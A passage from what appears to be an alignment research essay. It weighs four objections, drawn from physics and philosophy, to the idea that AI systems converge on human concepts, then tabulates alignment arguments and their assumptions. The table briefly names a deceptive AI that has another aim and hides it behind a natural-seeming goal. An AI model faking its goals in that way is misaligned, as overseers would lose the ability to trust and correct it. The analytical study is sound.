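The two views are compatible, since a problem can appear on every route without being the hardest problem on any of them. Wentworth's own estimates from 2020 give Byrnes some support, since they imply that most of the difficulty comes after the system has the concept.

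### Four reasons from physics and philosophy

*An Ontology of Representations*, from April 2026, attacks the inference from convergence to easier alignment. It gives four reasons for doubt.

The first is that even going from molecules to temperature involves choices. Physicists calculate a gas's entropy by counting the possible arrangements of its molecules. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists have to divide the possibilities into cells before counting, and the essay argues that nothing in classical physics determines which cells to use. But changing the cells' size makes little difference. Halving the cell for each of N molecules multiplies the count by 2ᴺ and raises the entropy of every state of the gas by Nk ln 2, so the differences between states stay the same. Energy, particle number and volume don't depend on the cells.

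The essay also notes that physicists have to assume a very orderly early universe to explain why entropy increases. But all observers in our universe share that past, so it gives them no reason to form different concepts. The essay's stronger point is that observers with other interests might group the possibilities in entirely different ways. Chaos allows few such alternatives in a gas, but there may be more in a city or an economy.

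Its second reason is that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, which don't blend smoothly into one another. For example, a theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness at the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool, and a full description needs ideas from the wave theory as well. A system that thinks at another scale may therefore have concepts that don't reduce neatly to ours. This is a good argument against the unique version of convergence, but a weaker one against the useful version, because a system that deals with people will need some concepts at the human scale.

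The third reason is that nobody observes the world passively. A thermometer takes heat from the bath it measures, and physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because their theory predicted the Higgs boson. The disturbance is tiny for everyday objects. A thermometer that needs 10 joules to warm by one degree, and starts 20 degrees colder than a 100-litre bath, cools the water by about 0.0005 degrees. Theories influence where people look but don't guarantee what they will find. Physicists also used the collider to search for particles predicted by the theory of supersymmetry, and so far they have found none.

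The fourth argument is that existing networks agree because they are trained on similar human data with similar methods. It is the most serious of the four, and it changes what the alignment arguments can guarantee. The essay accepts that the agreement is real and useful for interpretability, but attributes it to how companies currently train their systems, which could change.

Anyone who relies on mere agreement therefore has reason to watch for that change. The essay predicts that it will come when systems can run long programmes of experiments and collect their own data, and argues that present designs can't stay coherent long enough to do this. That may offer little reassurance, since the length of tasks AI agents can complete has been growing quickly.

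### The arguments side by side

| Argument | Abstractability | Human-compatibility | Convergence | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theory of abstraction can define what people value | For the things they value | For those same things | Not needed | A way to single out one concept |
| Researchers can read a network's concepts | Not needed | Not needed | Mere agreement with that network; convergence for new kinds of system | An accessible concept that the network uses |
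| Researchers can retarget a system's search | Only as support for the match in new cases | Only as support for the match in new cases | Mere agreement, accurate even for unusual plans | A general search with a replaceable goal |
| Systems become aligned by default | For people and their values | For values themselves | Predictors must learn values; mere agreement can replace this if they learn from human data | Data whose errors the system can't predict, and no deception |
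| A natural goal is easier to learn correctly | Not needed | Not needed | Mere agreement about the goal | Training that turns the concept into the system's aim |
| A natural goal is easier to fake | Not needed | Not needed | Mere agreement about the goal | A system with another aim and a reason to hide it |
| Alien concepts make disaster likely | Not needed | Not needed | Even mere agreement must fail where it matters | Very powerful agents that pursue goals |
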